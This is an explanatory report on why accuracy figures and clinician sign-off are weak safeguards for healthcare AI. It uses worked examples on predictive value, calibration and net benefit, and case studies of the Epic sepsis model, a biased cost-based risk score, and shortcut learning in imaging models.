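# Why accuracy tests and human sign-off are weak safeguards for healthcare AI

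## What clinical AI does, and how it is tested and supervised

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform or make decisions about patients' care. In machine learning, developers give a program many past cases, such as scans with the diagnoses attached, instead of writing the rules by hand. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit those cases. The result, called a model, then produces outputs for new patients.

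Doctors have used computer advice for decades. Older systems, such as alerts about dangerous drug combinations, apply rules that a doctor can check against her own knowledge. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that physicians override about half of those alerts. Most image-reading AI instead runs on neural networks, models built from layers of simple connected units, and its results typically come without an explanation. A doctor who doubts a result has little to check it against except her own reading of the scan.

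### Three kinds of clinical AI

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) distinguishes risk scores, diagnostic AI for images, and generative AI, and notes that regulators treat them very differently.

A risk score turns a patient's record into a number. A typical one, for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), uses heart rate, temperature and blood results in the emergency department and alerts staff when the number passes a cut-off. Hospitals often build such scores themselves, and many are unregulated. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes TriVerity, a regulated blood test whose algorithm uses the activity of a patient's genes to help staff triage suspected sepsis.

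An image reader takes a scan, a slide or a photograph and marks what looks abnormal. One such tool rates thyroid nodules on ultrasound by how strongly they suggest cancer. Regulators treat this kind of diagnostic software as a medical device.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and drafts documents in ordinary language. A family doctor might ask an LLM which diagnoses fit a set of symptoms, or have it draft a visit note that the doctor then corrects. Many of the LLMs that doctors use this way are general-purpose products that no medical regulator has examined.

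### What the FDA has authorised

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, publishes a list of those that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Of these, 1,230 (76%) are in radiology and 154 are in cardiovascular medicine, the second-largest category. The newest decision on the list dates from June 29, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), so the count is slightly out of date.

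The list also covers the three kinds of software unevenly, and most of its 1,614 entries are image readers. The FDA compiles it from product codes and device summaries, as MedTech Dive explains, and does not claim that it is complete. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) adds that the list leaves out software that is not regulated as a device, and that an authorisation does not show that any hospital uses the device. A risk score that a hospital built for itself may therefore never appear. Mesko found no authorised device that uses a language model.

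Of those devices, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Mesko notes that this route requires no new clinical trial. Only 21 devices went through premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

Language models pose their own testing problem because nobody can try every question a user might type. The FDA (2026) is taking comments until October 19 on a discussion paper that proposes benchmarking (scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks) followed by clinical confirmation. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the plan as borrowing from the way medical trainees are examined and credentialed. The benchmarks would cover clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, and the confirmation would take place under real or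 realistic conditions. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with clinicians reviewing a sample of outputs.

### One patient, from scan to outcome

Toro-Tobon opens with a case that shows where testing and review apply. An endocrinologist, a specialist in glands and hormones, examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. The case then proceeds in five steps.

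1. **Input data.** The scanner produces images, and the model receives them. It may receive nothing of what the doctor knows from the patient's history.
2. **Model output.** The model computes a score for the nodule. The score lies above the cut-off, so a flag appears on the screen.
3. **Clinician's decision.** The doctor accepts the flag or overrides it.
4. **Treatment.** The patient has a biopsy and perhaps surgery, or goes home with a date for the next check.
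5. **Outcome.** A real cancer gets early treatment or goes on growing. A harmless cyst stays harmless, with or without a needle in it.

An accuracy test measures only step 2, before any doctor has made a decision. The developer runs the model on images that were not used in training and compares each output with the reference standard. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing the patient's true condition. For a thyroid nodule, that would usually be a pathologist's examination of the tissue.

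Human review is supposed to happen at step 3. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a system for reading prostate MRI scans in which the radiologist sees the model's assessment and can confirm, modify or reject it, using facts about the patient that the algorithm never had. The thyroid case works the same way, but overriding the flag burdens the doctor more than accepting it. Accepting it may lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it means writing a justification and reassuring a worried patient. If the doctor overrides a correct flag, they have also delayed a cancer diagnosis and may be liable for the delay.

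Some products leave out step 3. The FDA describes a spectrum from assistive AI, which gives a person information for a decision, to autonomous AI, which acts without human intervention. Software that shows a radiologist where an abnormality might be is assistive, while software that identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist is autonomous. For products at the autonomous end, the claim of safety depends entirely on the accuracy of step 2.

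### Reading the accuracy figures

Suppose the thyroid tool assesses 100 patients, and tissue samples later show that 10 of them have cancer. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the nodule | 9 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 27 |
| Tool does not flag it | 1 (false negative) | 72 (true negatives) | 73 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

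A false positive is a finding of disease where there is none, and a false negative is a missed case. Four common measures come straight from the table:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of sick patients whom the tool flags: 9 of 10, or 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy patients whom it leaves unflagged: 72 of 90, or 80%.
- **Accuracy**, in the strict sense, is the share of all patients whom it classifies correctly: 9 plus 72 out of 100, or 81%. (In loose use, "accuracy" covers every measure in this list.)
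- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 9 of 27, or 33%.

The endocrinologist is looking at one of the 27 flags, so the relevant figure for her patient is the positive predictive value of 33%. A doctor who suspects a false alarm is more likely to be right than wrong, even though the tool finds nine cancers in ten. Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence, which is how common the cancer is among the patients tested, so it can differ between two clinics where sensitivity and specificity are the same.

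All four figures also depend on the cut-off. Suppose the developer raises it, and the tool now flags 11 patients, 6 of whom have cancer. Sensitivity drops to 60%, and the tool misses four cancers instead of one. Specificity rises to 94% (85 of 90) and accuracy to 91%. Accuracy rises because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes. Net benefit addresses this by weighting false positives by the harm of acting on them.

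Developers often report the AUC, or "area under the curve", which does not depend on choosing a cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The 100 patients above make 900 pairs of one patient with cancer and one without (10 times 90). If the patient with cancer has the higher score in 810 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a model that ranked every patient with cancer above every patient without it would get 1.0.

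The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In the FDA's example, a model predicts a 20% probability of breast cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with that prediction have the disease. Halving all of the model's predictions would leave its AUC unchanged, but those patients would then be given a risk of 10%, half the observed rate.

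### What "human in the loop" means

"Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. In radiology, according to *Clinical AI in Radiology*, this mostly means that a radiologist reads and edits what the software produced before it enters the patient's official record. The phrase causes some confusion because engineers also use it for people who help improve a model, for instance by labelling cases where its output is uncertain. The FDA's glossary uses this second meaning. The outputs of a model improved in this way can still reach patients unchecked.

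The definition covers only the arrangement. It leaves open whether the person catches anything, and two further terms mark the difference.

Nominal oversight is human review that is formally in place but rarely detects or corrects errors, so patients get much the same care as they would have without it. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* that much review of healthcare AI is nominal. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, quotes their claim that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints make oversight "symbolic rather than substantive". *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* suggests that nominal review can last partly because it may keep an institution in compliance with procedure.

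Effective oversight is human review that measurably reduces harmful errors made by the model and clinician together. Many writers instead define good oversight by the conditions it needs. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* says the clinician must also be able to carry on safely when the system is down. These conditions are reasonable to ask of a hospital, and a reviewer who lacks them will probably fail. But a reviewer could have all of them and still approve errors, so this report defines effective oversight by its result.

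Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The endocrinologist would show it by sending the patient for a biopsy because the tool flagged the nodule, despite what she saw on the screen. A doctor can also show it by passing quickly over a nodule because the tool didn't flag it. Knowable Magazine describes a related habit, automation complacency, in which people who work with a reliable system for a long time become less alert to its rare mistakes. If that is right, people may check a more accurate tool less carefully.

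Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told the magazine that one rough check is to compare how often a radiologist agrees with a tool against how often the tool is right. If the tool is right on 95 scans in 100 and the radiologist accepts 99 of its results, the radiologist has accepted at least four wrong ones.

### The safety argument

The usual case for trusting clinical AI is that the model is accurate and a clinician will catch the remaining errors. Toro-Tobon reports that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes the assumption behind this approach, that the provider in the room knows the patient and the local health system and can therefore ensure that the AI is used safely.

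Langlotz imagines an AI tool that finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the 5% that the tool misses, because people and machines make different mistakes. If their misses were independent, the radiologist would find 90% of the nodules the tool missed, and together they would miss only one nodule in 200, far fewer than either would alone. But this requires the radiologist to search each scan as carefully as if the tool were not there.

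The thyroid table shows what else has to hold. The tool was wrong about 19 patients and right about 81. Let *c* be the share of wrong outputs that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the doctor mistakenly overturns. The number of wrong decisions left after review is then

19 × (1 − *c*) + 81 × *w*

If *c* is 90% and *w* is zero, about two wrong decisions remain, and the safety argument looks very good. If *c* falls to 10%, 17 remain, nearly as many as with no review. Mistaken overrides also matter, because there are so many right outputs to overturn. A *w* of 5% adds four wrong decisions.

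An accuracy test measures the 19 and the 81 for the patients in the test set, but not *c* or *w*, because no clinician takes part in it. Anyone who relies on the argument assumes that *c* is high and *w* is low among doctors who, as Toro-Tobon points out, already care for patients at the limits of their time and attention.

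## What accuracy figures leave out

The thyroid tool was wrong about 19 patients in 100. That figure comes from a group in which one patient in ten had cancer, and it counts every error equally. The tool can be much less useful in a clinic that sees healthier patients, or one where a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless biopsy, even if the developer ran the test flawlessly.

### The same tool in a healthier population

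A formula shows how far positive predictive value drops as a disease gets rarer. If all the terms are proportions,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The numerator is the share of all patients who are sick and are flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share who are healthy but are also flagged.

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a specialist clinic where half the patients are sick, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the false alarms add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the predictive value is 0.45 / 0.50, or 90%. In a screening programme where 2% are sick, it is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. Counts per 1,000 patients make the reason plain:

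| | Half are sick | 2% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 450 | 18 |
| False positives | 50 | 98 |
| False negatives | 50 | 2 |
| True negatives | 450 | 882 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The tool performs equally well in both places, but the screening programme includes 980 healthy people whom it could wrongly flag as ill. Accuracy is 90% in both places, so it does not reflect this difference.

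Accuracy also makes a useless rule look good when few patients are sick. At 2% prevalence, a rule that never flags anyone is 98% accurate but misses every sick patient. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, has the same weakness, because the useless rule scores 98%, close to the tool's 99.8%.

### Correct ranking, wrong risks

Many models estimate each patient's risk, and a doctor or hospital then uses the estimate to decide what to do. This only works if the estimates are about right, and a model with an excellent AUC can still get them badly wrong.

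*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In data from 894 women, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but its predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers. The actual number was 434, which is 23% higher.

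That much error is tolerable for some purposes. The paper's extreme case is dividing every prediction by 100. The AUC would still be 0.91, but a surgeon who followed the model would recommend conservative surgery to every woman.

The usual check is a calibration plot, which plots the share of patients who turned out to have the disease against predicted risk, so that points on the diagonal mean the two agree. ADNEX's curve lay above the diagonal at almost every level of predicted risk, which means the model underestimated risk. A plot can also show errors that cancel out in an average, as when a model overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others. But good calibration on the plot only describes groups. Patients with the same predicted risk can differ in ways the model doesn't capture, and Van Calster and colleagues consider perfect calibration for every combination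 of patient characteristics unachievable in practice.

The AUC also doesn't show which cut-off to use, and a hospital has to pick one. Some developers pick the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They want the cut-off to be based on the medical decision, such as how likely cancer must be before advanced surgery is worth it.

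Plain accuracy can be higher for the worse model when the cut-off is chosen because one error is more harmful than the other. Guidelines often recommend advanced surgery at a cancer risk of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's underestimates of cancer risk, its risk estimates improved but its accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell. The correction moved more women above 10%, which caught more cancers but added an even larger number of false alarms. Accuracy fell because it counts a false alarm and a missed cancer equally.

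### Putting a price on false alarms

Net benefit builds that decision into the score. Let *p* be the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, *B* the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. For a patient whose risk is exactly *p*, the expected benefit, *p* × *B*, equals the expected harm, (1 − *p*) × *H*. It follows that

*H* / *B* = *p* / (1 − *p*)

At *p* = 10%, the ratio is 1/9, so a doctor who treats at that risk is accepting up to nine needless treatments for each sick patient treated. Net benefit uses the ratio as the price of a false positive. With TP and FP as the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients,

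net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the screening programme above, the tool finds 18 sick patients per 1,000 and raises 98 false alarms. At *p* = 10%, net benefit is 0.018 − 0.098 × 1/9, or about +0.007. At *p* = 20%, where a false alarm costs a quarter as much as a true positive gains, it is 0.018 − 0.098 × 1/4, or about −0.007. The figures only mean something beside the two policies that need no tool at all:

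| Policy | Net benefit at *p* = 10% | Net benefit at *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patients whom the tool flags | +0.007 | −0.007 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everybody | −0.089 | −0.225 |

A net benefit of +0.007 is equivalent to finding seven sick patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At −0.007, switching the tool off would be better than using it. The two columns have the same tool, patients and error counts, and differ only in how bad the treatment is for someone who doesn't need it. *p* might be well under 10% if a flag leads to a second blood test, but 20% may be too low if it leads to surgery.

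The tool is useful only when *p* is between about 0.2% and 16%. Net benefit reaches zero when *p* equals the positive predictive value, here about 16%. Flagged patients have that risk on average, so treating them does net harm if treatment is only worthwhile at a higher risk. Among the 884 unflagged patients, two are sick, about 0.2%, and if treatment is worthwhile even at that risk, the programme should treat everybody.

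Doctors and patients will disagree about *p*, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable values. For a model that outputs risks, the cut-off moves along with *p*. Discussions with clinicians in several countries gave a range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, and Van Calster and colleagues found that the model had a higher net benefit than "treat everybody" and "treat nobody" throughout that range. At 10%, the model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery, calculated from their counts. The model improved on that policy only a little, despite its AUC of 0.91, because almost half of the women had cancer and operating on all of them was already a fairly good policy.

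### Errors that an average hides

Net benefit assigns one weight to all false positives and one to all true positives, even though some errors do more harm than others. Suppose two chest X-ray tools each misread 20 images in the same set of 1,000. The first misses 20 small, harmless scars, while the second misses 15 such scars and five collapsed lungs that needed treatment within the hour. Both tools are 98% accurate, and if the developer counts any overlooked abnormality as a false negative, they also have the same sensitivity and net benefit. Someone would have to look at the misread images to know which tool to refuse.

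Clinicians also need to know whether the errors form a pattern. In *When Accuracy is Not Enough*, trainee radiologist Rohit Reddy gives the example of a model with an AUC of 0.96 for collapsed lung. That figure does not show whether the model does badly on trauma patients lying on their backs, or on images from portable machines. Reddy argues that an occasional random false alarm is manageable, but a failure that recurs in one clinical situation can cause harm systematically. If patients in that situation make up five scans in a test set of 1,000, failing on all of them lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

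Reporting results for each subgroup helps only when the subgroups are large enough, as Reddy acknowledges. Five scans are far too few, because a tool that misses one in five patients in a subgroup will still get all five right about a third of the time. A random sample of ordinary patients won't include enough cases of a rare emergency, so a developer who wants to know how a tool handles one has to collect those cases on purpose.

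### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems sells record software that many US hospitals use, and supplies with it a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used the first version, released in 2018. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored every patient every 15 minutes, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%).

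Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. They then counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a cut-off within Epic's recommended range:

- The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total.
- It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.
- About 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis, which means eight patients to evaluate for each case found.
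- It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

The last figure is the best guide to what the model added, since the other patients it caught were already getting treatment. These 183 patients were 7% of all sepsis cases, and there was one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

These counts also show that accuracy would have revealed little. At a cut-off of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, while a model that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%. By the net-benefit formula, following the alerts was better than checking everybody or nobody only if the lowest sepsis risk that justified a check was between 5% and 12%. That range favours the model because the calculation gives it full credit for patients whom clinicians had already begun to treat.

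Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset by when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh considered this definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

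Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would spare doctors and nurses false alarms. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Epic is right that different staff need different cut-offs, and 183 patients is not a trivial number. But the model missed two-thirds of cases even at the low cut-off and would have missed more at a higher one, and its AUC of 0.63 does not depend on which cut-off is chosen.

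The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers said they suspected that the model's data encoded clinicians' own suspicions. A warning is most useful before clinicians suspect sepsis, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's success rate at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before that point, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

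#### The second version

Epic started work on a replacement sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new model uses a different kind of algorithm and an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the new model and more than 100 still using the old one.

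*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model at the same sites. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, so the new model does more than detect clinicians' existing suspicions. This is a real improvement, and the 2021 figures no longer describe the model Epic sells.

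False alarms remain the weak point. At cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but a predictive value of 20%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUC of only 0.85 but a predictive value of 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases also differed between sites. It was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

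The sensitivity figure also leaves out some early cases. The model cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total. Live alerts during the study may also have made the model look more accurate than it is, because an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely.

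Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by running the second version at three hospitals near Boston without showing staff its scores. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations and gives two AUCs for the same model and patients, 0.86 and 0.62.

The higher figure comes from the common method, which keeps one score per hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, that is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest of the whole stay. This leaves out false alarms that sepsis patients set off earlier. It also favours the model because half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours, so they had few chances to score high. For the lower figure, the researchers took a score every hour and checked whether sepsis followed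 within the next eight hours. The predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one.

Staff at the bedside see alerts one at a time, so the second method is closer to their experience. When the researchers also suppressed further alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals do to limit alert fatigue, the AUC dropped to 0.53, close to guessing. An early false alarm could suppress a later, correct alert. These hospitals had not tuned the model, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would help. The tuned sites in the four-system study reached AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 with a similar hour-by-hour method, but staff there would still have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

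The overall figures also covered very different groups of patients. In the Boston data, sensitivity was 62% overall but 35% in patients under 34, a group with only 54 cases. Among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half the cases, the AUC was 0.75.

Epic's separate model for children did worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of 166,943 emergency visits in New York, in which the model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and 22% of those in Black children. Its positive predictive value was 3%. With so few cases, a model that never raised an alert would have had a negative predictive value of 99.9%, so the 99% that TechTarget counts in the model's favour is weak evidence that it can detect sepsis.

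### Which measures to report

Because of examples like these, some researchers abandon AUC when a disease is rare and use measures such as F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC. It measures only whether sick patients tend to score higher than healthy ones, and the rarity of a disease doesn't make that result misleading. They treat how common a disease is as separate from how serious an error is, and see no reason to expect a measure of ranking to reflect the seriousness of errors.

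F1 also has faults. It ignores true negatives, which make up 882 of every 1,000 patients in the screening example. It also falls from 0.90 in the specialist clinic to 0.26 in the screening programme, although the tool tells sick patients from healthy ones equally well in both.

The defence holds as long as nobody uses AUC alone to decide whether a model is useful. Van Calster and colleagues themselves say that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. According to the Boston study, the AUC of a model that scores patients repeatedly means little unless the researchers state which scores they counted.

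Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, they warn against 15, including plain accuracy and F1. They recommend that every evaluation report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit, with a decision curve
- a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the disease

Sensitivity and specificity, or the two predictive values, may also be reported as descriptive measures. *Transforming sepsis management* gives them more weight and asks for sensitivity and positive predictive value at the alert cut-offs hospitals would use. The number of false alarms per true alarm is probably the easiest figure for a ward to use when deciding whether it can cope with an alert. But it doesn't show whether the alert is worth having, because that also depends on how much harm each false alarm does. Neither of the 2026 evaluations of Epic's second version lists net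 benefit among its measures, so a hospital that wants to know has to choose its own *p* and calculate net benefit itself.

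## Errors that the test data hide

Net benefit, calibration and the AUC are all calculated by comparing a model's outputs with the answers in a test set. If those answers are wrong, or the test patients and images differ from those at the hospital where the model will be used, it can do well on every recommended measure and still fail in use.

Developers usually make a test set by holding back part of the data they collected for training. The held-back patients are new to the model, but they come from the same hospitals, scanners and years. The test data therefore share any quirks in the training data, and a model that has learned those quirks gets a better score for it.

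### The wrong target

A model learns to predict a label, the outcome its developer attached to each past case. When nobody has recorded the outcome that matters, developers often use a proxy label, something easier to measure that usually correlates with it.

The best-known example is a commercial risk score that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help was for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted how much a patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their later costs and their health.

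The algorithm's score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, so a developer who checked the model against its own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. But at the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

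Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the cut-off. In a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until those at the margin were equally ill, their share rose to 46.5%. No real model could count on getting that far, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model has to predict. The researchers therefore also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each one ranked highest:

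| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" compared three models, trained to predict patients' total health costs, their avoidable costs, or their number of active chronic conditions. All three predicted reasonably well, so overall performance gave little reason to prefer one. But the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group was nearly twice as high with the model trained on chronic conditions as with the one trained on total costs.

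Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected very little of the under-selection of Black patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost then reduced one measure of the bias by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a later method meant to catch biased labels earlier, and applies it to the same choice between costs and chronic conditions. The paper reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. But the method can only choose among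 recorded outcomes, and even a count of chronic conditions leaves out those that no doctor has diagnosed.

Li and Wang (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* that a model trained to recognise cancer in tissue may also flag cancers that would never have become clinically important. The endocrinologist's tool could therefore identify a cancer correctly and still lead to an operation that did the patient no good.

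### Shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers trained X-ray models on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. The sources also differed in ways unrelated to the lungs, such as how staff took and processed the images.

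Suppose the images of infected patients all came from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, and a model learned only to tell the two collections apart. Its AUC would be 1.0 on held-back images from those collections, but 0.5 at a new hospital where both groups of patients go through the same scanner.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for this in practice. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of the resulting models on thousands of X-rays. They used many models because a single bad one could have resulted from chance in training. The models performed worse on X-rays from new datasets. When the team traced the cues behind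 the predictions, they found evidence that the models relied on differences in how the images had been taken.

Those COVID-19 models are now dated, but shortcuts have turned up in other tools. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites studies of pneumonia detectors that learned features of particular hospitals, and of hip-fracture models that relied on facts about the patient and the process of care.

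A shortcut may do no visible harm as long as the cue and the disease appear together. The errors show up in patients who have the disease without the cue, and they may be the ones who most need the tool.

### Hidden subgroups

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, and the drain shows up on X-rays. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) audited a model trained and tested on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

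The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was present. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients already being treated with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, whose collapsed lung could still kill them. The overall AUC of 0.87 matched an earlier published result and hid this gap, since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. One label covers several groups that look different and carry different risks, and nobody has recorded which group each patient belongs to. It can happen even when the model doesn't rely on a shortcut. A hip-fracture model in the same paper had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only about 90% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but roughly a third of the misses. A doctor can usually see a badly displaced fracture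 without help, so a tool could help most with the subtle ones.

The arithmetic is simple. If 5% of the patients with a disease have a rare form of it,

overall sensitivity = 0.95 × (sensitivity for the common form) + 0.05 × (sensitivity for the rare form)

Here are invented figures for a tool that works well on the common form and badly on the rare one:

| | Patients with the disease | Found by the tool | Sensitivity |
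|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Rare form | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 95% |

The tool misses 30 of the 50 patients with the rare form, but its overall sensitivity is still 95% because so few patients have that form. Even raising sensitivity for the rare form from 40% to 90% would increase overall sensitivity by only 2.5 percentage points, so progress would be hard to see too.

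Finding such a group is difficult if nobody knows to look for it. Developers can list the important subgroups in advance and label them, but they will miss any they didn't think of. They can also inspect the errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare group may contribute too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried software that sorts cases into clusters. It worked fairly well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors showed drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. It barely separated the known subgroups on X-rays of bones and joints.

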